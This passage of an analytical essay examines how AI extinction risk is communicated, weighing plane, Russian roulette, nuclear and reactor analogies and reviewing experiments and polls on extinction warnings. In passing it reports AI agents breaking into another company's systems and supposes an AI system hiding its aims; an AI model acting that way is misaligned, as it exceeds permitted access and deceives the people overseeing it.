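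These counts are good evidence that the press talks about much more than doom. They are a weaker guide to what the public hears, because they usually give every article the same weight. Coxon's 110 million views are probably more than years of sober articles about business software would get in total. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the warnings of earlier years to matches struck on damp ground, which mostly burned out within a small community. Lambert argues that by September 2026 hacking incidents and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had dried the ground out, and that fear is "the simplest story". Lambert also notes that, of the many views about AI safety the public could have taken up, the one that reached them was among the most extreme.

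The counts also don't measure accuracy. Extinction could be a theme in one AI article out of fifty, and that article could still give the wrong deadline. An ordinary reader is unlikely to notice the mistake, because the next such article may not appear for months.

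## What analogies convey and what they distort

A speaker who worries that a bare 10% means little to an audience can compare it to something familiar. The most popular comparison is with boarding an aeroplane that half its engineers think has a 10% chance of crashing. This helps people see how large 10% is, but it brings in facts about aeroplanes that may not apply to AI.

### Would you board the plane?

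At a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin compared AI to a plane that might crash. They run the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that had previously campaigned against social media companies. The center's video of the talk, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), has had more than three million views. According to a transcript, Harris and Raskin told the audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. They then asked who would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of going down, and added that companies were "rapidly onboarding people onto this plane".

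Two weeks later, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), an essay in the New York Times, opened with the comparison, putting the plane first and the survey second. Unlike the talk, the essay mentioned disempowerment as well as extinction, but it described the respondents as researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", when the survey had recruited researchers who had published conference papers. The difference matters because the engineers in the comparison built the plane they are worried about.

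The American news anchor Lester Holt later asked Raskin for his own view of the risk. In the transcript, *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, Raskin replies "I don't know!" and goes straight to the plane comparison, to which Holt responds, "Leave me at the gate!" By using the comparison, Raskin answered a question about his own estimate with other people's estimates.

The plane analogy is still in use. On 30 November 2026, the political newsletter post *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (BrooklynDad_Defiant!, 2026) applied it with a single Nobel laureate in the role of the engineers, using the laureate's estimate of 10% to 20%.

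### How bad is a 10% chance of crashing?

The airlines' trade association counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one in 4.8 million (IATA, 2026). The average for 2021 to 2025 was one in 5.6 million, according to Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*. The United Nations' aviation agency, which counts accidents differently, had a 2025 rate of 0.11 per million departures, or about one in 9 million, according to Flight Safety Foundation.

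A 10% chance is 560,000 times the five-year average, and 480,000 or 910,000 times the 2025 rate, depending on which of the two figures is used. If a tenth of that year's flights had crashed, there would have been about 10,600 crashes a day. The comparison shows anyone who thinks of 10% as a low number, as Lina Khan seems to have thought of 15%, that no airline could operate at that level of risk.

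But a flight is over in hours, and the survey question had no deadline. If the 10% is spread evenly over a century, the daily risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/36,525), or about 1 in 350,000, the same as taking 16 ordinary flights every day. If it is spread over ten years, as in Hubinger's post, the risk is like taking about 160 flights a day. Both numbers are far below 560,000, but they still represent far more risk than any passenger accepts, especially with the whole of humanity on board.

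### What the listener takes on board with it

People know how safe planes are because planes have crashed and investigators have studied the wreckage. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023), responding to the essay on Twitter, called the comparison "wildly misleading" for this reason. He wrote that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and a great deal of data, while the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers".

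The plane analogy can also mislead readers about why experts give a particular figure. Engineers working on a real plane would all have the same test results, so if half of them put the chance of a crash at 10%, a passenger could reasonably conclude that somebody had found a crack in the wing. AI researchers can give the same figure because they have no test results and don't want to rule anything out.

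Giansiracusa also shares the suspicion that AI experts benefit from alarming claims because these make their technology seem powerful. Airlines, by contrast, gain nothing by calling flying dangerous, so an engineer who says it is dangerous is believable.

Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, objects to the plane analogy because there is no plane yet, nor even a blueprint. He compares asking today's researchers about superintelligence to asking the Wright brothers about the dangers of a jumbo jet. The objection was fair in May 2023 but is weaker now, after a year in which AI made what Axios calls "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy and in its ability to speed up AI research. Axios also has a version of the analogy that avoids the objection, in which Boeing's head of safety gives a one-in-ten chance that the *next* generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe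 and admits that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

The airplane comparison is too mild in one respect, because a passenger can refuse to board but nobody can opt out of superintelligence. NASA's limit for a crewed launch is a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew, and If Anyone Builds It's *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated* points out that the astronauts are volunteers who have accepted the danger. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits and estimated that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. Later researchers argued that much of this gap came from dread and the fear of mass death rather than from choice itself, but those fears apply to extinction too.

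The plane analogy also leaves out the possible benefits of AI. A passenger who refuses to fly loses only a trip, whereas AI might cure diseases. Sundin notes that respondents to the same 2022 survey gave an average chance of 24% to an extremely good long-run outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one. People can disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk, but the analogy makes the question seem settled.

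### The defence: tolerance, not evidence

People who defend such comparisons can reply that the comparisons are about what anyone should tolerate if the 10% estimate is roughly right, and were never meant as evidence for the estimate.

In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil risk assessor makes the same case using a refinery instead of a plane. In a well-run American refinery, the highest risk that managers routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of one death, about the same as an average American's risk of dying in a car crash. AI has no past cases to count, so the engineer uses the 5% to 10% estimate from the AI Impacts survey. The engineer notes that the comparison is unfair because it sets a whole field's total risk against one project's annual risk and ignores AI's possible benefits. Even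 so, an estimate that high would stop work at once in any mature industry.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wants developers to be required to meet a risk threshold before they release a system. The columnist Tanit Koch reports his suggestion that people accept a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, and might accept a one-in-100-million chance of extinction by AI. Some chief executives acknowledge a risk nearer one in ten, ten million times higher than the figure he suggests for AI.

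This defence is good because it holds even if the estimate contains large errors. If the researchers' 10% were a hundred times too high, the actual risk of 0.1% would still be 5,600 times the risk of a fatal accident on a flight. A critic who calls the numbers made up has to show that they are too high by a huge factor, not merely unreliable.

But audiences miss the "if." Harris and Raskin gave the survey result and the plane analogy in consecutive sentences, so most of the audience will have come away with both a standard for judging the risk and the impression that engineers had measured it. Harari and colleagues did better in their third paragraph, which gives no probability. They wrote that drug companies can't sell medicines without safety checks and laboratories can't release new viruses to impress shareholders, so AI companies shouldn't be free to release powerful systems either. Giansiracusa,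 who had just dismissed the plane analogy, wrote "Amen to this!!" in response to the comparison with drugs and viruses.

### Russian roulette

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six and compared it to Russian roulette. The analogy matches his estimate, since one bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives the same odds. It also conveys that the players create the danger themselves, as Ord thinks humans create nearly all of the existential risk they face. He puts natural risks at only about 1 in 10,000 per century.

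Russian roulette suggests the wrong timescale. A player pulls the trigger once and knows the result immediately, but a one in six chance over a century is about 0.18% a year, or 1 in 550. The analogy also makes the risk seem too precise. A revolver has a known number of chambers, while Ord warns that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put this one anywhere from 1 in 18 to 1 in 2. Finally, a player can't improve the odds by trying harder to survive, whereas Ord's figure already allows for the chance that humanity will take these risks more seriously, and he wrote his book to make that happen.

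A reader who sees the comparison in a story about AI could also think it describes the risk from AI alone. Ord's one in six covers all causes, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. His figure for AI alone is one in ten.

Russell used the same image in February 2026 without giving a number. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him saying that governments which let private companies play Russian roulette "with every human being on earth" are failing in their duty. His point is about consent, since players of the real game risk only their own lives. A listener may still infer a one-in-six chance of extinction, because those are the odds of dying in a single turn of the game.

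The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected the comparison to Russian roulette in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence. He thinks building it is more like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive is going to die of something and superintelligence might prevent that. A patient can sensibly agree to such an operation even if it has a 10% death rate, although few people would play Russian roulette at those odds. But patients normally decide for themselves whether to have surgery, whereas a few developers would be taking this risk on behalf of everyone.

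### Pandemics and nuclear war

The one-sentence statement of 2023 placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority. Other comparisons concern how the dangers work. Harris and Raskin opened their talk by asking the audience to imagine a phone call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944. Bove reports that Russell believes the chief executive of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but can't do it alone, because rivals would overtake the company and investors would remove its leader.

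The nuclear comparison explains this trap well, and it reminds people that governments have sometimes agreed to limit a weapon. It describes the danger itself less well. Unlike a warhead, an AI system might have aims and hide them, and states can count each other's missiles more easily than they can inspect each other's software. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, Raskin says that "Nukes don't make better nukes", whereas AI can help make better AI, so a small lead might grow quickly.

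The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of the world's people by 2100 (4% against about 2%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). A comparison with nuclear war could therefore overstate the danger from AI if the speaker means mass death, or understate it if the speaker means extinction.

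### The reactor and the meteorite

Analogies can just as easily make a risk look small. In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, a three-year project led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team had almost no serious accidents to count, so they drew up chains of failures, such as a burst pipe followed by a pump that doesn't start, estimated the chance of each step and combined them. The executive summary compared the results with the risks of other disasters. These are some of its figures for the United States.

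| Event | At least 100 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Meteorite impact | once in 100,000 years | once in a million years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in a million years |

The memorable conclusion was that a hundred reactors were about as dangerous as meteorites. But the table mixed figures of very different quality. The figures for plane crashes and hurricanes came from records, and the meteorite figure came from the known frequency of impacts. The reactor figure came from a long calculation that would be wrong if the team had missed a way for a reactor to fail.

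The comparison also counted only deaths soon after the accident. Elsewhere the study estimated that its worst accident, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor per year, would kill about 3,300 people quickly. Cancer would then kill roughly another 1,500 a year for some thirty years, or 45,000 in all. The table therefore left out cancer deaths, which many people feared most from reactors and which a meteorite would not cause.

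A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study at the commission's request and reported in September 1978. The group liked the method and wanted regulators to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were confident that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. They were harsher about the executive summary, which they considered a poor description of the report and open to misuse in public debate. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

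Ten weeks later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The study had put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American power stations had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years by then, so if the estimate was right, the chance of even one melt was below 5%. One accident can't refute that estimate, but it fits what Lewis's group had said about the uncertainty. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted, about one for every 4,000 reactor-years. Russell's one in a million is better understood as a level of safety people would like than as one they have had.

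In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for managers of chemical plants that ranked risk comparisons by how likely the public was to accept them. The highest-ranked comparisons were of the same risk at two dates, a risk with an official standard, or two estimates of the same risk. Comparisons of unrelated risks, such as a factory's emissions with smoking or driving, ranked lowest. A neighbour who is told that the plant is safer than her car tends to take this to mean that she has no right to complain, even though she chose the car and benefits from it.

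This advice was sensible, but the ranking was untested. In 1990, Emilie Roth and colleagues showed people 14 of the manual's example comparisons and found little relation between the ranking and how acceptable people found them. By the manual's ranking, the plane with the worried engineers is among the worst comparisons and Russell's threshold is among the best, except that no regulator has yet set an official standard for extinction risk.

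Aviation has also been used to reassure people about AI. Fortune (2023) reports that Yann LeCun said in June 2023 that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet by then, and turbojets later became extremely reliable, partly because engineers learned from disasters. Two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and other manufacturers learned to design against it. Engineers can't learn from an accident that kills everyone. LeCun also picked a technology that turned out well, and the same reasoning applied to leaded petrol could lead to the opposite conclusion.

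### Do metaphors change minds?

Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky ran the best-known experiment on this subject in 2011. They had people read one of two short reports on rising crime in an invented city. Both reports contained the same statistics, but one described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it. In one version of the experiment, 71% of those who read about a beast proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police and prisons, compared with 54% of those who read about a virus. The rest wanted to deal with causes such as poverty. When asked what had influenced them, people mostly pointed to the statistics, and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

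Gerard Steen and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in four experiments published in 2014. They also tested a version with no metaphor, which made no difference either. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied a year later that opinions about crime had shifted, so the original answer options no longer distinguished well between respondents. They found the effect again with revised options. Their explanation may be right, but the effect isn't robust if it depends on which answers people can choose from.

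Pooled results suggest that metaphors are slightly more persuasive than literal language. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined studies comparing the two and found an average correlation of 0.07 between metaphor and persuasion, roughly the difference between 53.5% and 46.5% of an audience agreeing. The effect was much larger when a message used a single fresh metaphor, early on, for a familiar subject. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stephanie Van Stee also found a small advantage for metaphor. The crime result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.18, but that study compared two metaphors that steered people toward different views, which should produce a bigger gap than comparing one metaphor with none.

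Research on AI has tested other effects of metaphors, such as how they change people's judgments of a system. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had people work with a chatbot after reading a metaphor for it, such as a toddler or a trained professional. People whose metaphor suggested less competence rated the chatbot more highly afterwards, although a hidden human provided the same quality of help throughout. So a metaphor may not affect people in the way its writer wants.

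No experiment seems to have tested how the plane, the revolver or any other analogy affects people's estimates of the chance of extinction. The crime studies are an imperfect substitute because they measured which remedy people preferred, not how likely they thought an outcome was. If they apply at all, they suggest that a listener who pictures a plane will think of safety certificates and one who pictures a bomb will think of treaties, even if both were told the chance of extinction is 10%.

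### A test for any analogy

A reader can check a comparison by writing down answers to four questions, first for the familiar risk and then for the unfamiliar one.

1. What exactly happens, and over what period?
2. How does anyone know the probability?
3. Who bears the risk, and could they refuse it?
4. What do they gain by taking it, and what happens if they don't?

The comparison is informative where the answers match, but where they differ, the reader should ignore what the familiar case suggests. The answers for the reactor and the meteorite differ on the second question, and also on the first once the cancer deaths are included.

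It also helps to compare analogies that use the same probability. Many people who would refuse a flight with a 10% chance of death would accept an operation with the same chance if they were dying anyway. Their choice depends on how much they stand to gain and whether the operation can wait until surgeons are better at it. A speaker who compares AI to the flight or the operation should therefore say how much people stand to gain from AI and whether building it can wait until developers know how to do it more safely.

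## How extinction warnings affect concern, trust and action

Several teams have tested how people respond to extinction warnings, though nobody seems to have tested whether the plane analogy changes anyone's mind. Most of the teams gave people something alarming to read about AI and asked for their opinions straight afterwards. People usually became more worried, but it is much less clear whether they would act on it.

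### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru had made a similar complaint. If they are right, reading about extinction should make people worry less about biased software or job losses.

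*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with opening sentences about AI catastrophes, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject differed. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

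These are some of the changes among people who read the catastrophe headlines. The last column gives the chance of seeing a change that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
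| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these results fits the distraction theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms almost half a point lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, so the correction matters, because three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck alone. The drop narrowly failed the corrected test and didn't recur in the third experiment. The average change across the two experiments was a drop of about 0.15 points, which is good evidence against a large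 distraction effect but doesn't rule out a small one.

People also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two as about equal, which is odd if they understood catastrophe to mean human extinction. Perhaps they used the scale to show how seriously they took each subject.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment used five headlines, which is far less exposure than a month of news. Its questions also prompted everyone to think about both catastrophe and more immediate harms, such as biased software. Someone who reads about extinction in the news gets no such prompt and may not think about biased software that day. An editor who runs a story on extinction may also drop one on deepfakes. The main test doesn't measure the effect of losing that coverage, because it compared the catastrophe headlines with no headlines.

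Critics are often more worried about institutions than about readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but argues that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A government could fund an office for catastrophic risk by cutting staff who deal with discrimination, even if no voter's opinion had changed. Some critics also argue that warnings increase hype and investment, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development then made people worry about extinction.

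Bender and Gebru's other objection was that extinction talk makes the technology seem responsible for what companies do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found that it made little difference. But they also gave 97 Americans three articles about severe risks from AI, and asked them before and after reading to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various accidents. Afterwards, the readers blamed developers about as much as before but described a chatbot in more human terms, so the articles may have changed how they thought about AI without changing whom they held responsible.

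### What an article or a talk can do

Participants in Hou and colleagues' study took a much worse view of AI's effect on society after reading the alarming articles. Their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if the reading had changed their views than if it hadn't. They also became less confident that safety testing works, though this evidence is weaker because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. The results were inconclusive for participants' views on whether humans might lose control of AI, even though this was closest to the articles' warnings.

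For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Alexia Georgiadis asked people directly about extinction. Each of ten groups of 50 people read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles. Georgiadis didn't check how long the change lasted, and had no control group. Some people who have just watched a video about extinction will guess which answer the researcher hopes for and give it.

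These were short messages, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people need to hear the argument. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in the same survey before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

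Although the median rose by 20 points, 61% of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Participants had to choose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as its value. The median jumped because the middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which takes only a few people crossing 60%. The average rise of 6.4 points is close to the 6.8 points that Georgiadis found after a single article or video, but the audiences and questions were too different for a proper comparison.

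| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The talk changed newcomers' views most, as expected, since people who know an argument well have already adjusted their beliefs to it. The decrease among experts came from just two people and may be due to chance.

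There is little reason to expect the same result from the general public. The participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed. Soares was one of the two people who analysed the results of his own talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, and also that participants may have felt social pressure to give higher answers.

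### Fear and the missing remedy

Johanna, an Oxford master's student, tested whether the tone of a warning matters. She divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining how powerful AI could lead to catastrophe, and the fourth read nothing. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one began with fear and moved to hope.

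The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most. After reading it, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high" on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% in the control group. The article also produced the strongest support for a six-month pause in some AI development. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which limited its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, apparently because its readers found it more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work. The differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, but an automatic summary on the forum where she posted the results included the unqualified claim that the hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI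 regulation".

She calls the work "highly imperfect" and says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. She also didn't randomly assign people to believe that regulation works, so those who believed it may already have been more willing to support an agency.

Her findings do fit decades of research on fear appeals, most of it about health. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totaling more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages worked on average, moving the typical recipient to about the 61st percentile of people who hadn't received one. They were about twice as effective when they included assurances that people could take the recommended action and that it would help. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear backfired.

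Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had reached a harsher conclusion in 2013, that a greater threat changed behaviour only when people had high confidence in the remedy. They used only experiments that varied both the threat and that confidence. There were few of these, so the disagreement isn't settled. Both analyses still support the advice to include a remedy.

That advice is easier to follow for smoking than for extinction, because a smoker can stop and benefit personally. A voter who is frightened of superintelligence has to believe that a law would work and that one more signature or phone call would help pass it. Alarming articles may even weaken the belief that a law would work, if Hou and colleagues' result on safety testing is right.

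The research helps explain a common complaint about Jacob Coxon's warning. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no executive who should resign. A friend had asked her about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it", and she thought everyone should be asking the second half. She also criticised him for offering no emails, screenshots or examples of companies ignoring danger. These complaints concern the remedy and his credibility, and those were the two things besides fear that seemed to matter in the dissertation. Coxon could have dealt with the first complaint in one sentence by naming a law he wanted, but evidence from inside a company is much harder to publish.

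### Which message people prefer

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, and they tested this advice on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw every message about three times. This method shows people's preferences more clearly than a rating scale, which lets them give every message high marks.

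Jobs performed best of the six themes, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their results when they call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

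"Performance" in this test meant being chosen over other messages. The test aimed to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody counted signatures or calls. The scores are also relative. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 10% of readers to sign and one about extinction would persuade 9%. If everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, it would win every comparison between the two, and the extinction message could finish last while still being worth sending.

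Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could write about extinction. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. Without it, the theme would have scored around zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A better line might likewise have raised the score for existential risk. Weapons of mass destruction came third, which hints that people will listen to a message about mass death if they can picture how it happens.

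In the organisers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a problem for the organisers' preferred theme, because a message can do best in the test by being about something people already worry about, without making them any more likely to call a senator.

Besides the two authors from the Seismic Foundation, the team included one from the campaign agency Blue State and one from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make warnings about it look weak, but they did have a strategy to defend. A campaign group could check the result cheaply by randomly sending each supporter an email about either jobs or extinction and counting how many in each group sign.

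Hoes and Gilardi came closer to measuring action, because their early experiments included a petition for responsible AI development. But their article focuses on the ratings and doesn't report how many people signed.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Soares worries that hedged warnings make listeners take the danger less seriously. Speakers who give numbers often worry instead that people will stop trusting them if they sound too sure. Most of the relevant experiments are about statistics and weather, because nobody seems to have given one group an extinction warning with a percentage and another group the same warning without it.

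In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People read about facts such as the unemployment rate, presented as a single figure, a figure with a range, or a figure with a written statement that the true one might be higher or lower. The range made people see the figure as less certain but reduced their trust only slightly. The written statement reduced trust more.

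This suggests that an expert who says "between 5% and 20%" loses little trust by giving the range, and less than one who says "about 10%, but it's very uncertain". But the unemployment rate is a fact that statisticians measure with some error, whereas a p(doom) range shows only how unsure one person feels.

In a 2019 study by Lauren Howe and colleagues, Americans had more trust in climate scientists whose predictions of sea-level rise included both a best and a worst case than in those who gave a single figure. Adding only a worst case didn't increase trust. The gain disappeared if the scientists added that they couldn't quantify the full effects because nobody can predict storm surges.

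In Howe's experiment on sea level, giving a full range increased trust, but adding a remark like Geoffrey Hinton's admission that nobody can estimate the risk sensibly cancelled the increase. By analogy, Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" might earn less trust than a full range would, and Hinton's admission might cancel the benefit of the range he gives. He should still keep making it, because it is true and such a remark took away only the extra trust that the range had earned in the experiment.

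### When the disaster doesn't come

If an expert estimates a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years, humanity will probably survive the decade even if the estimate is right, and many people will then remember the warning as a false alarm.

Studies of other disasters differ on how much harm false alarms do. A 2009 study by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. However, when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed people in South Carolina who had been told to evacuate for two hurricanes in 1996 that came ashore elsewhere, few said the false alarms would stop them from leaving next time. People expect the officials who order evacuations to be cautious, and they could see that the hurricanes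 were real. An AI researcher whose predicted date for a catastrophe passes may have no comparable evidence that the danger was real.

Stating a probability seems to help forecasters keep people's trust. In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Cutting the number of false alarms made participants only slightly more willing to follow the advice. Adding the chance of freezing to the forecast raised their trust and improved their decisions. Sarah Jenkins and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which an event happens after an expert has said it probably won't. Experts who had called the event "unlikely" lost more credibility than those who had given it a 20% chance.

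These results favour Hubinger's way of speaking over Yudkowsky and Soares's unqualified prediction, at least for anyone who expects to still be speaking in public in ten years. But participants in the road experiment made dozens of decisions and could learn how to act on a 30% chance of ice, while nobody can practise that way with extinction.

### Polls before and after September 2026

Coxon's posts and Hubinger's 10% estimate reached more people than any of these experiments, so polls taken before and after might show how such a warning affects a whole country. However, few pollsters asked the same question both times.

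YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In November 2023, 43% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% again that June (YouGov, 2025). Other pollsters worded the question differently and got very different results. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 survey in which 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In the poll behind The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), only 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon's post, has the highest figure.

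| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | November 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| YouGov | March 2025 | The same | 37% |
| YouGov | June 2025 | The same | 43% |
| Yahoo and YouGov, in SmarterArticles | October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% |
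| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

These polls can't be read as a trend in fear of extinction, because they surveyed different groups and asked different questions. Read that way, the last two rows would mean that fear nearly tripled in a summer, after halving in the previous eight months. The Argument polled registered voters, while the others polled adults. More importantly, someone who thinks extinction has a 2% chance can be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and still deny that extinction is likely.

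Even YouGov's wording is ambiguous. A reader commenting on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a forum post about the question, pointed out that people might report how worried they are after allowing for how unlikely extinction is, or only how bad they think it would be. The wording also produces strange comparisons. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, about the same share as for AI alone, although that question also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

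Reports published in the week after Coxon's post had the same difficulty. Express News' *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی* (2026), an Urdu report on a Politico survey of 2,064 adults, says 63% of Americans believe that AI can end humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says about two-thirds see a "moderate risk". Neither figure has an equivalent from August to compare it with.

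In Quinnipiac's one real comparison over time, 53% of Americans thought in September 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The warnings therefore didn't transform opinion about AI in general, although people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI's effect on their daily lives. McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, three weeks before Coxon resigned, that worry had been growing for years. If a poll found more concern in late September, researchers would need to separate Coxon's effect from that trend and from the effect of the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

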